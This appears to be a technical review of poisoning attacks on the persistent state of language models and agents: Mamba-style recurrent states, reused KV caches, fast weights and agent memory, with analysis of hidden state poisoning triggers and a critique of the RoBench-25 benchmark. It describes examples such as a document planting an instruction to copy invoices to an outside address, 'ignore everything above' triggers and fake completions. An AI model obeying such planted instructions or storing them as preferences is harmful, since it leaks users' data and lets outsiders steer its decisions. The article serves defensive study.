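# Poisoning the persistent state of recurrent models and memory-equipped AI agents

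## Where models and agents keep what they have read

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The system therefore has to carry information forward, often in a form that no user sees, such as blocks of numbers inside the model or notes that an assistant saves and reloads later. Poisoning here means feeding the system hostile input that changes this stored information, so that the change keeps affecting the system's behaviour after the input is no longer present.

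Suppose a user asks an office assistant built on a language model to summarize a supplier's document on Monday. The document contains an instruction for the assistant to send a copy of every outgoing invoice to an outside address. On Friday, with the document long closed, the user asks the assistant to invoice a customer, and the assistant also sends a copy to the outside address. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, with an email instead of a document. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and leak all the later ones too.

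A model's visible context is the text it receives for its current answer: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the software has pasted in. The supplier's document is not part of Friday's visible context, so a user or operator could read all of that text without finding the document. The system kept the instruction through the week in some other form.

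### Prompt injection, and why it usually ends with the session

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. It works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and the material to work on. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this missing boundary as one of nine weaknesses it identifies in agent memory systems. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if, like the supplier's line, it sits in a web page, email or file that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

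Such an attack ordinarily ends with the session, which is one bounded conversation or task with its own history. The software then discards that history and starts the next session from a fresh context, so the hostile line cannot return. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out how much safety reasoning depends on this reset. As long as the reset holds, a designer need only check that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. Persistent storage removes that guarantee. Prompt injection needs its text in the active context every time, as Dash and colleagues note, while an attack on memory needs only one successful write.

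Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, ran a test like the Monday and Friday example. They gave an agent a hostile request in a fresh sandbox, ended the session, deleted its conversation history, and kept only the files and other state the agent had left behind. Then they opened a new session with a harmless request. Averaged over five models and three kinds of work (e-commerce, travel and finance), the new session served the attacker's aim in 41.9% of cases.

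### The four stores

**Recurrent state.** A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, which it uses instead of rereading earlier text. It updates the block at every token, roughly by shrinking what is there and adding the new token's contribution. State space models (SSMs) such as Mamba work this way with a linear update rule. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) explains that Mamba's block starts at zero and that each token determines how much old content survives and how much new content goes in. This selectivity makes the model good at keeping what matters, but it also gives whoever writes the input some control over what the model forgets.

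**KV cache.** Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and its own, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_T K_{1:T}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{1:T}$$

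Here $q_T$ is the query of the current token, $K_{1:T}$ and $V_{1:T}$ hold the keys and values up to that token, and $d_k$ is a scaling factor. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Unlike a recurrent state, this cache grows with the text.

Providers also keep caches and reuse them for later requests. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among those that do. The traditional method reuses a cache only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, so the stored vectors are the ones the model would have computed. A newer method, position-independent reuse, reuses a passage's cached vectors wherever the passage appears, whatever text comes before it. This saves more computation, but the vectors differ from those the model would compute in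 the new prompt, because above the lowest layer a token's key and value also contain information from the tokens before it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) calls the vectors computed after some earlier text the conditioned cache, and those computed from the passage alone the plain cache. The difference between the two can hold traces of text that the system has since discarded.

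**Fast weights.** A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training is over. In a fast-weight design the model goes on changing some of them while it runs, and uses them as memory. The memory module that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, propose is a small neural network that trains on the incoming text. In its simplest form the update is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

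where $M$ stands for the module's parameters, $x_t$ for the new input, $\ell$ for a loss that measures how badly the module recalls the association it should store, and $\theta_t$ for the step size. Input unlike anything before it gives a large gradient and so a large change; Behrouz and colleagues call this quantity surprise. Their full rule adds momentum, so that the text following a surprising passage also leaves a mark, and a decay term that lets old content fade. In principle an attacker could exploit this by writing text that surprises the module, though a large change to the weights is still some way from a change of the attacker's choosing.

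**Agent memory.** The last store is outside the model. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, may save notes, facts or past experiences and load them in later sessions. Dash and colleagues sort the contents into facts about the user or the surroundings, records of the agent's actions and their results, and step-by-step procedures for the agent to follow. They regard procedures as the most damaging target because they directly determine what the agent does. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the software searches the memory before each session, puts the results ahead of the user's request, and writes new entries when the session ends.

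If the assistant saves the supplier's line to a file in its working folder on Monday and opens that file on Friday, the effect is the same as if it had saved a note. Xie and colleagues count files, databases and the state of connected applications as persistent state, and Ding and colleagues add permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments.

| Store | What writes to it | What reads it | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? | Can someone delete one item? |
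|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | Every token, through the model's update rule | The recurrent layers, at each token | Until the prompt ends, unless the software saves the state | No | No: everything shares the same numbers |
| KV cache | Every token, in each attention layer | The attention layers, at each later token | Until the request ends, or longer where the server keeps it for reuse | Not directly, only the matching text if someone kept it | Yes for a passage's own entries, no for its influence on later entries |
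| Fast weights | Training steps on the incoming text | The model, when it queries the memory module | Until the software restores the starting weights | No | No simple way: many inputs change the same weights |
| Agent memory | The agent or its memory software, when it saves an entry | The memory software, which adds the entry to a later context | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Usually, since most entries are text | Yes for the entry, but copies and summaries may remain |

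By default, the stores that people cannot read are also the ones that disappear soonest. A recurrent state or a set of fast weights would carry the supplier's line from Monday to Friday only if the software saved the numbers and loaded them again. A KV cache would do so only if it stayed on a server and matched something in Friday's request. Agent memory needs no special arrangement because it is designed to last. It can also copy the attacker's line. Yang and colleagues found cases in all five memory systems they tested where later writes produced more entries containing the poison, so deleting the original note would have left some of it behind.

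Recurrent layers are common in large open models, nearly always mixed with attention layers in a hybrid design. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines Mamba layers with attention, has 550 billion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens of context. According to NVIDIA's page for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, that model has 60 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that keeps its state as a matrix. The hosting company Vultr lists a similar mixture for Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and for the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) reports that the smaller model previews Qwen4's architecture, so the Qwen4 model that Alibaba opened on 4 December 2026 probably has recurrent layers too. Some agents also keep memory across sessions.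 Dash and colleagues tested two of them, OpenClaw and Hermes, the second of which also turns finished tasks into reusable procedures. They cite real incidents of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock.

### How long counts as durable

Claims that an attack "persists" can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate three grades.

*Within-prompt* durability means that the effect outlasts the hostile tokens while the model is still processing the same prompt. Le Mercier and colleagues test for this by putting a short trigger after some research abstracts, adding more abstracts, and then asking about the ones before the trigger. The damage has to survive the added abstracts to affect the answers. The trigger is still in the prompt, however, so an operator who read the prompt would find it.

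*Post-deletion* durability means that the effect remains after the system has discarded the text. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for cache reuse, suggests how this can happen. Its developers placed a family name in front of a passage, computed the vectors for both, and kept only the passage's part of the cache. A model that later used that cache could occasionally produce the name, which appeared nowhere in the passage. The paper mentions this only in passing, and it concerns leakage rather than an attack, but because of it the developers now compute each document's cache from the document alone.

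An effect has *cross-session* durability if it reaches a later session, with a fresh context and perhaps a different task. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which an imported note contains an instruction to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a default rule, which remains after someone removes the note. In a later session the agent completes its task, so the user has little reason to suspect that an outsider has redirected one of the agent's decisions.

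These grades can't be ranked simply from weak to strong, because how long an effect lasts is separate from how hard it is to detect. An effect that crosses sessions through agent memory puts text back into the visible context. On Friday, the saved preference about invoices appears before the user's request, where a careful operator could spot it. A reused cache can influence an answer with no hostile text anywhere in the input, which makes the effect harder to find even if it lasts only an hour. This effect can also cross sessions, as on the servers Zhang and colleagues consider, where one user's cached passage is reused for another user's request. An experiment that measures how long an effect lasts may provide no evidence about how hard it is to detect, and vice versa.

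### Erasing and planting

Poisoning can mean erasing something a system knew or planting something the attacker chose. In the office example, erasing alone might remove the user's rule against sending invoices outside the company, but it would not give the assistant an outside address to send them to, which the attacker could plant.

Le Mercier and colleagues use "poison" to mean erasing. Their hidden state poisoning attack (HiSPA) is a short input that overwrites much of what a recurrent model's state held, an effect they call partial amnesia. They warn that an agent might lose track of a safety constraint, an access restriction or a passage's confidentiality label. They also report that these inputs make ordinary prompt injection more successful against Jamba, a hybrid model built mostly from Mamba layers. The instruction that Jamba followed was still in the prompt, so the result does not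 show that a recurrent state can store an attacker's instruction and cause the model to act on it once the text is gone.

The two effects also need different evidence. A drop in accuracy is enough to show erasing if harmless text of similar length does not cause the same drop. Evidence of planting requires the system to produce the attacker's chosen result more often than it would without the attack. Zhu and colleagues score their attack on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong option for each question in advance and counting a success only when the model picks that option.

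### What the attacker can reach

The supplier in the example can only write a document. Most work on agent memory assumes an attacker with similarly limited access. Dash and colleagues rule out any attacker who can read or edit the memory, change the operator's instructions, pose as the user or watch the model's internal workings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker adds text to a single tool result and then does nothing for the rest of the run.

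Some attackers also know the model's weights, which anyone can get if the model is open. Le Mercier and colleagues test triggers written in plain language without access to the model, as well as triggers optimised using its internals. Zhang and colleagues optimise their hostile text on a private copy of the model and never touch the victim's cache. Knowing the weights makes an attack stronger, but the attacker still delivers it as ordinary input.

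Other attacks assume that the attacker can write to the store directly. Xie and colleagues point out that AgentPoison, an earlier attack on agents' knowledge bases, makes this assumption. So do several attacks on KV caches that Zhang and colleagues review, in which the attacker overwrites part of the cache or flips individual bits in it. These experiments show that the contents of a store can steer the model, but they do not show whether a hostile document could put those contents there. An attacker with that much access to a server also has simpler ways to do harm.

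An attacker can also act earlier, altering the training data or the weights before release so that the model responds to a later signal, which may itself be innocuous. If the model then behaves badly long after the signal has passed, its state carried something forward, but only because the tampering had prepared it to. The same signal might have no effect on an untampered model.

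## How long an input lasts in a recurrent state

Old content leaves a recurrent state only by shrinking, by a factor that varies from token to token. How long a hostile line of text lasts therefore depends on the product of these factors, and Mamba's update rule is simple enough to work out much of this by hand.

### Mamba's update rule

Each layer of Mamba updates its state with

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

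where $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $x_t$ is the layer's input at the current token, $A_t$ shrinks the old state and $B_t$ controls what the token adds. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, give each component of the state a decay rate $a$, a negative number fixed after training. At every token the layer also computes a positive number from its input, the step size $\Delta_t$. The component's transition factor is then

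$$e^{\Delta_t a}$$

With $a = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old content, a step size of 0.7 keeps about half, and a step size of 5 keeps less than 1%.

The step size also affects how much the token adds. In the simplest case, with one component, $a = -1$ and $B = 1$, the rule becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the step size. Here the old content loses exactly the share that the new token gains. Gu and Dao designed this on purpose. A filler word such as "um" can get a $g_t$ near 0 and leave the state alone, while the boundary between two unrelated documents can get a $g_t$ near 1 and clear it. They count the reset as an advantage, since earlier state space models had no way to drop irrelevant history. A hidden state poisoning attack triggers the same reset while the history still matters.

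The full model links erasing and writing less rigidly, because $B_t$ also depends on the token. A token with a large step size and a small $B_t$ erases much of the state and writes little, while one with a small step size and a large $B_t$ erases little and still adds content. The second is closer to what someone planting an instruction would want. The update rule permits both, but a trained model may not have tokens that do either well.

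### Half-lives

Applying the rule over and over, from a state of zero, gives

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

The direct contribution of input $j$ is what it added at the time, multiplied by the transition factors of all later tokens. For a single component, the product of those factors is $e^{a(\Delta_{j+1} + \cdots + \Delta_t)}$, so forgetting depends only on the component's decay rate and the sum of the step sizes since the input. If every later token has the same factor $f$, the contribution halves every $\log 0.5 / \log f$ tokens, which is about 693 tokens for $f = 0.999$.

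| Transition factor at every token | Half-life in tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.003% | almost nothing |
| 0.98 | 34 | 13% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | about 69,300 | 99.9% | 99% |

An untrained Mamba model already covers much of this range. Gu and Dao start training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and decay rates of −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 components per channel (a channel is one of the parallel strands of a layer's state), the factors run from 0.999 down to about 0.20. Some components therefore start with a half-life of hundreds of tokens, while others lose most of their content at each token.

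In real text, however, the factor varies from token to token. One token with a factor of 0.01 shrinks a component as much as 4,600 tokens with a factor of 0.999. How long a planted line lasts may therefore depend less on how much text follows it than on whether that text contains a few tokens with large step sizes.

In the most favourable cases, a recurrent state can retain an input for a very long time. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer model on a toy recall task, in which the model sees one token follow another and must produce the second when the first appears again. The model trained on sequences of 256 tokens but still answered perfectly on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, because it had learned to keep the relevant token and ignore everything in between.

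Language models trained on ordinary text do much worse. In *LAMB*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters on RULER, a set of long-context tests, at 16,000 tokens. It averaged 0.27%. They then set the step size to zero in the slow-decaying channels for tokens they judged unimportant. This makes the decay factor exactly 1 and the token's contribution zero, so the state in those channels doesn't change. With the same weights, the average rose to 33.96%, and the score on the easiest retrieval test rose from 0 to 99%. This is good evidence that later tokens had been destroying the information, but it doesn't show whether the cause was decay or interference, because skipping a token prevents both.

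### How few tokens can overwrite a state

Le Mercier and colleagues use the same product to work out how long an erasing trigger has to be. Suppose that every token in the trigger keeps at most a fraction $r$ of the old state, with $r$ below 1. After one token the old content has at most $r$ times its former size, after two tokens $r^2$, and after $L$ tokens

$$r^L \lVert h \rVert$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the size of the state just before the trigger. Now let $m$ be the largest contribution that any of the available trigger tokens can make, and put the token that makes it last, so that nothing in the trigger shrinks it afterwards. The new contribution is larger than all that remains of the old state once $r^L \lVert h \rVert < m$, which means

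$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h \rVert / m)}{-\log r}$$

If $r = 0.5$ and the old state is 50 times as large as $m$, the formula gives 5.64, so six tokens are enough. The number of tokens needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the old state, so a much larger state offers little protection. If it were 5,000 times as large as $m$, thirteen tokens would be enough.

Even when the last token's contribution is larger than the old content, the old content can still be 78% as large after six tokens, and a model might well recover something from it. In the original example, the old content takes thirteen tokens to fall to 1%.

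The fraction $r$ has to hold for every component, so the slowest-decaying component determines it. If a channel has its initial decay rates, which range from −1 to −16, a token that halves the slowest component leaves only 1/65,536 of the fastest. A trigger long enough to overwrite the slow components will therefore have erased the earlier contents of the fast ones much sooner.

Every token has a factor below 1, so enough ordinary text also satisfies the condition. With $r = 0.999$ and the same ratio of 50, the formula gives about 3,900 tokens. A trigger has the same effect on the state as a long enough document, but it takes only half a dozen tokens and happens at a point the attacker chooses.

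Le Mercier and colleagues tested the prediction on the first layer of a Mamba model. They built six-token triggers one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the one that worked best. They measured this by the cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) between the state after a text plus the trigger and the state after the trigger alone. If the trigger had erased the text completely, the two states would be identical. Over 100 runs, the best similarity was 0.997, and the effect grew roughly exponentially with each added token, as expected from the bound. Their later attack experiments showed, however, that overwriting the first layer was not enough to ruin the model's answers.

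### Useful and planted content fade together

The transition factors at later tokens don't depend on who wrote the earlier content, so within one component, a user's rule and an attacker's instruction shrink by the same proportion at every token that follows both. Anything that lengthens a model's memory therefore preserves both for longer. Ye and colleagues' method, for example, would preserve a hostile passage for as long as a useful one if it scored the hostile passage as important.

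An input's strength in the state depends more on when it arrived than on who wrote it. Suppose the user of the office assistant gives the rule against sending invoices outside the company, and the supplier's hostile line comes 2,000 tokens later. If both were equally strong when written and the factor is 0.999 throughout, the rule has 13.5% of its original strength when the hostile line arrives. The ratio between the two then stays fixed, whatever text follows, because each later token multiplies both by the same number.

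For the same reason, a strongly erasing input is a poor defense against poisoning. It erases an earlier planted instruction and the user's rule in the same proportion. An attacker who wants to erase earlier content and plant an instruction has to erase first, as Le Mercier and colleagues did when they put a trigger before an injected instruction to Jamba. The attacker also can't control what the model reads next. If the supplier's document ends and the model clears its state when a new one starts, the planted line may not last ten tokens.

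All of these lifetimes are measured in tokens, so a state doesn't decay while it is stored. *PICASO* (Liu, Achille and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "database of states", in which a system processes each document once, stores the resulting state, and loads it whenever a question needs that document. (With Mamba, the system must also save the last few inputs to each layer, usually four.) If a system processed a hostile document on Monday and loaded its state on Friday, the document would still have its full effect.

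### The spectral horizon bound

A similar calculation limits how long any content can last. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, a paper mainly about a detector for these attacks, states the limit in terms of the spectral radius $\rho$, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix in absolute value. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so $\rho$ is just the largest transition factor, the one that belongs to the slowest component. Let $S$ stand for the largest amount that new inputs can build up in the state, and say that the old state $h_0$ is lost once its remains fall below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $S$. The number of tokens until then, $H$, satisfies

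$$H \le \frac{\log\left(\kappa \lVert h_0 \rVert / (\varepsilon S)\right)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

Here $\kappa$ corrects for non-diagonal matrices and equals 1 for diagonal ones. Setting $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the trigger-length formula, with $S$ in place of $m$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the denominator is close to $1 - \rho$, so lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the horizon.

For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Bonetto reports a $\rho$ of 0.98 and a ceiling of about 1.17 million tokens, but a measured horizon of at most about 1,000. Bonetto attributes the gap to the ceiling being an upper limit, not a forecast. The bound assumes the same $\rho$ at every token, whereas real factors fluctuate and the low ones cause most of the loss. It also leaves out interference from later inputs and the limit on how many separate facts a model can store and read back. One could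 add that the bound follows only the slowest-decaying component, so anything stored in the others disappears sooner.

These are good reasons to expect some gap, but not a thousandfold one. Most of the gap looks like a numerical mistake in the ceiling. The formula gives a ceiling of about 620 tokens for a $\rho$ of 0.98, using the paper's other values ($\kappa = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$) and assuming $\lVert h_0 \rVert$ and $S$ are equal. The paper itself estimates about 1,150 tokens for a $\rho$ of 0.99, and a lower $\rho$ can't give a longer horizon. A ceiling of 1.17 million would need a $\rho$ of about 0.99999. The measured figure isn't a firm limit either, because the recall test stopped at 1,000 tokens.

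The qualitative prediction has better support. In 500 recall trials at distances from 10 to 1,000 tokens, Bonetto found accuracy above 80% when $\rho$ was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85. In a separate test, scaling down the transition matrices in every layer so that $\rho$ could not exceed 0.99 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. This drop is surprisingly large, since the cap is above the model's reported average of 0.98. The model may rely on tokens where $\rho$ is almost exactly 1, which an average would hide, or the scaling may disrupt the model in some other way.

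### Why one input cannot be subtracted

Since the state is a sum, it's natural to ask whether a defender could compute the poison's term and take it away. In a single layer this would work. Let a model read a useful text $u$, a hostile passage $p$ and some further text $v$. Write $s_u$, $s_p$ and $s_v$ for the states that each would produce alone, and $A_p$ and $A_v$ for the accumulated products of the transition matrices over $p$ and $v$. The final state is

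$$h = A_v A_p s_u + A_v s_p + s_v$$

Subtracting $A_v s_p$ removes what the passage added but doesn't restore what it erased, because $s_u$ is still multiplied by $A_p$. If $p$ erased most of the earlier state, $A_p$ is close to zero, and dividing by it would magnify rounding errors until the result was useless. A defender who had saved the separate pieces could instead rebuild the clean state as $A_v s_u + s_v$. Liu and colleagues prove that combining saved pieces this way is exact for one layer.

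It stops being exact with two. The second layer takes the first layer's output $y_t$ as its input, and computes its step sizes from it:

$$h^{(2)}_t = A(y_t)\,h^{(2)}_{t-1} + B(y_t)\,y_t$$

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) includes this dependence in its general definition of such models. When a layer's inputs are fixed, each token multiplies the old state and adds a term to it. But the hostile passage leaves traces in the first layer that change the second layer's input, $y_t$, at every later token, so the second layer's $A_v$ and $s_v$ depend on that passage as well as on $v$.

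Suppose a harmless word in $v$ would normally have a transition factor of 0.99 in the second layer, and the altered input makes it 0.5. The second layer then loses half of what it had stored, perhaps including the user's rule about invoices. The term $A_v s_p$ doesn't include that loss, so subtracting the term can't restore what was lost. In a model with dozens of layers, each layer processes the altered output of the one below. The only sure way to find the clean state is to run the model again without the passage.

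A half-life measures only an input's direct contribution to the state of one layer. The input's effect may last longer if a deeper layer has copied it into a component that decays more slowly, or if the model writes text under the poison's influence and that text enters the state as new input.

The single-layer formula still works fairly well as an approximation. Liu and colleagues used it to combine the saved states of several passages in a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, then measured the prediction loss on answers to questions from the MSMARCO dataset. The loss was 2.42 without any passages, 1.42 when the model read them all in sequence, and 1.56 with the combined state, which therefore kept 86% of the benefit. They also left out one passage at a time to find which one an answer depended on, and this worked slightly better than rereading the remaining text. But these were ordinary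 passages with separately saved states. Removing an attack from a state that has already absorbed it is harder, and even a small leftover error could contain the part of the attack that matters.

### One factor per head in Mamba-2

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which divides each layer's state into groups called heads. At each token, Mamba-2 shrinks everything in a head by a single transition factor, whereas Mamba lets the components of a channel decay at different rates.

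Le Mercier and colleagues show that the contraction bound carries over unchanged, with $r$ now the largest factor in any head. Within a head, the attacker's job is easier because a single factor near zero erases the head's entire state. Across heads, it is harder because the attacker needs tokens that produce low factors in many heads at once. If a trigger gives one head a factor of 0.5 per token and another 0.999, then after six tokens the first keeps 1.6% of its content and the second keeps 99.4%.

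They describe this as a constraint that Mamba's attackers don't face. That seems too strong, because Mamba's channels can have separate step sizes too. The layer computes those step sizes from a small shared set of numbers, though, so they probably tend to move together. In their tests, ready-made triggers had mixed effects on Mamba-2, and only a targeted search found triggers that worked reliably.

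Separate heads could help an attacker plant content in the state. Content that reaches a head with a decay factor near 1 can survive an input that erases the other heads. The user's rule can also survive if it is stored in that head.

Bonetto measured an average spectral radius of 0.29 in the Mamba-2 layers of Zamba2, a hybrid model with 2.7 billion parameters, compared with about 0.9 in the small pure Mamba model. Bonetto attributes this to the attention layers taking over much of the long-range memory, which leaves the recurrent layers to forget quickly. If content were multiplied by 0.29 at every token, it would halve in less than one token, though a few heads could still keep nearly everything despite the low average. If this explanation is right, a hostile line that still affects such a model thousands of tokens later is more likely acting through the KV cache than through the recurrent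 state.

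## Experiments that erase a state space model's memory

The contraction bound predicts that a few tokens can overwrite most of a recurrent state, but not how much worse the model's answers will get. Le Mercier and colleagues built the RoBench-25 benchmark to measure that. They found a small effect in Mamba. Their evidence that the effect carries over to large hybrid models is much weaker than it first appeared, partly because they made a mistake in how they read the answers.

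### How RoBench-25 works

Each prompt begins with the abstract of a scientific paper. A short trigger comes next, then up to six other abstracts as a distraction, and finally two true/false questions about the first abstract. With all six, the model has to keep the first abstract in memory through about 1,600 tokens of unrelated text.

The benchmark uses 120 abstracts from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, chosen because they were too new to be in the models' training data. Each abstract has one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and a second model checked them. The questions test recall of details. For example, one question is whether a paper reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter model on every benchmark, when the abstract compares it only with an 8-billion-parameter model.

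The seven standard triggers are in plain language. Some are instructions to ignore everything above. Others are fake completions, lines written to look like the model's own earlier answer, such as a statement that it has no memory of the conversation. Le Mercier and colleagues also tested every trigger in four versions of the prompt, with or without a warning at the start to disregard any later order to forget, and with or without a reminder at the end to use the first abstract. The reminder helped, but the warning made the answers worse, perhaps just because it added more text to process.

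Guessing gets half of the questions right, so the benchmark converts accuracy into a score that starts from there. It is a version of the Heidke skill score, which dates from a 1926 paper on wind forecasts. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, then

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}\right) = \max(0,\ 2a - 1)$$

A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means it makes no mistakes. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.02, and if a model's accuracy starts near 50%, a small loss of accuracy causes a large percentage fall in its score.

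The benchmark tests within-prompt durability, and it tests only erasing, since none of the questions has an answer that the attacker chose in advance.

### Mamba loses a few points from a low start

Without a trigger, Mamba-2.8B answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, for a score of 0.23. The seven triggers lowered this score by an average of 62%. Five had a statistically significant effect, lowering accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, showed no such loss.

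Mamba initially scored only 11.5 points above guessing, and the 62% fall is a loss of about seven of those points. The model was already failing to use most of what the abstract contained, either because its state had not kept the details or because it is bad at answering questions. It is therefore a poor subject for a study of memory loss, and a model that fell from 95% to 60% would be far more convincing.

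A difference in training also weakens the comparison with SmolLM3-3B. That model was instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained to answer requests and keep to a format, whereas Mamba-2.8B has only learned to continue text. An untuned model of any architecture might take a fake answer in the middle of the prompt as a sign of what kind of document it is continuing. Le Mercier and colleagues had no comparable instruction-tuned Mamba to test. They did test Pythia-2.8B, an untuned transformer of the same size trained on the same text, and report that the triggers improved its score. This supports a difference between the architectures, but it also suggests that a short insertion can shift a weak model's score for reasons unrelated to erasing.

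The effect in Mamba is probably not just noise. Each trigger's result is based on 960 answers (240 questions in four versions of the prompt), which would give a standard error of about 1.6 points if the answers were independent. Because the same questions recur, the answers are not independent, and the smaller of the five effects are less certain than the larger ones.

### A parsing error that looked like total amnesia

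One trigger, a mock system alert with several exclamation marks, seemed to do far more damage than the rest. Mamba's measured accuracy under it was zero. This is suspicious, because a model that had forgotten everything would still get about half of the questions right.

Le Mercier and colleagues traced the zero accuracy to an error in their own code and corrected it. The code converted the prompt and answer tokens back into text together, then removed as many characters as the original prompt contained and treated the rest as the answer. With this trigger, the conversion changed the prompt's length by one character, so the cut also removed the first letter of the answer. "True" became "rue" and "False" became "alse", and the scoring counted all 960 answers as wrong. Reading the answer directly from the generated tokens gives an accuracy of 59.7%, only 1.8 points below the result with no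 trigger.

The same letter went missing from the answers of three transformers, SmolLM3-3B and two Llama models. It also went missing when the alert told the model to keep the information, and a version of the alert that was about chickens scored as badly as the attack. The error also affected an automated search for stronger triggers. Of the 146 candidates the search tried on Mamba, 38 scored near zero for this reason alone, and the authors now exclude them. A search that chooses its next candidate by benchmark score alone will tend to find flaws in the scoring, because those flaws produce the lowest scores.

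The correction also undermines a result that the authors didn't withdraw. They had looked for signs of the attack inside Mamba by measuring the norm (the overall size) of each block's output at the token just after the trigger. In blocks 28 to 37, a larger norm went with a lower benchmark score. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97. The norm there was 9.49 with no trigger and between 9.80 and 12.06 with one. From this they proposed that the trigger first overwrites the state of the first block, and that the middle blocks then amplify the disturbance at the point where the model retrieves facts.

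The reported correlation of −0.97 seems to depend on the false zero for the mock alert. That condition has the largest norm, 12.06, but we now know it did almost no harm, so its accuracy should be near the top of the range instead of at the bottom. A rough calculation from the reported accuracies suggests that the corrected correlation could hardly be stronger than −0.4, which would leave the second stage with little support. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence with only eight conditions.

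### Erasing, obeying or answering badly

A trigger that tells the model to forget could work in at least three ways. It could shrink the old state, as the theory predicts. It could leave the information in place while the model follows the instruction not to use it. Or it could disrupt how the model answers questions without affecting its memory.

Le Mercier and colleagues compared triggers with harmlessly worded counterparts to separate the effect of a trigger's form from that of its instruction to forget. The most damaging trigger in their search on Mamba was a fake completion stating that the content above was unsafe and had been deleted. It reduced accuracy by 7.5 points, from 59.2% to 51.7%. Its counterpart, which stated that the content was safe and had been kept, still reduced accuracy by 5.4 points. The researchers conclude that the form of a fake completion causes most of the loss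 and the instruction to forget contributes little.

That conclusion rests largely on one pair. The full list of triggers contains nine pairs of fake completions, where one describes forgetting or discarding and the other describes remembering or keeping. The forgetting versions lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average and the remembering versions by 2.3, and the forgetting version lowered it more in eight of the nine pairs. So the form and the meaning of a fake completion seem to matter about equally. Even this may exaggerate the role of meaning, because the search favoured triggers with low accuracy, and some of those will have scored low by luck. With 240 answers per trigger, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points.

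Obeying an order to forget therefore can't be the whole explanation, since a model told to remember has received no such order. But the results from the harmless counterparts don't show that the state was erased. A model that answers "true" to everything gets exactly half of the questions right and scores zero, even if it remembers the abstract perfectly. A fake answer just before the distracting text could plausibly lead a weak model to do this. To rule this out, one could train a simple classifier to read facts about the abstract directly from the state, with and without the trigger, or ask questions with more than two possible answers.

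The optimised nonsense triggers overwrote the first layer's state without ruining the answers. The fake completions made the answers worse, but their effect on the state was not measured as directly. It is therefore plausible, but not demonstrated, that the contraction described by the bound leads to worse answers.

### Mamba-2 and the search for better triggers

The second version of Mamba-2.7B scored even lower on the clean benchmark, at 0.117, or 55.8% of answers correct. The standard triggers had no consistent effect on it. Three reduced the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, but three others raised it, and the mock alert raised it to 0.267. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy, about as large as the loss that the best triggers caused in Mamba.

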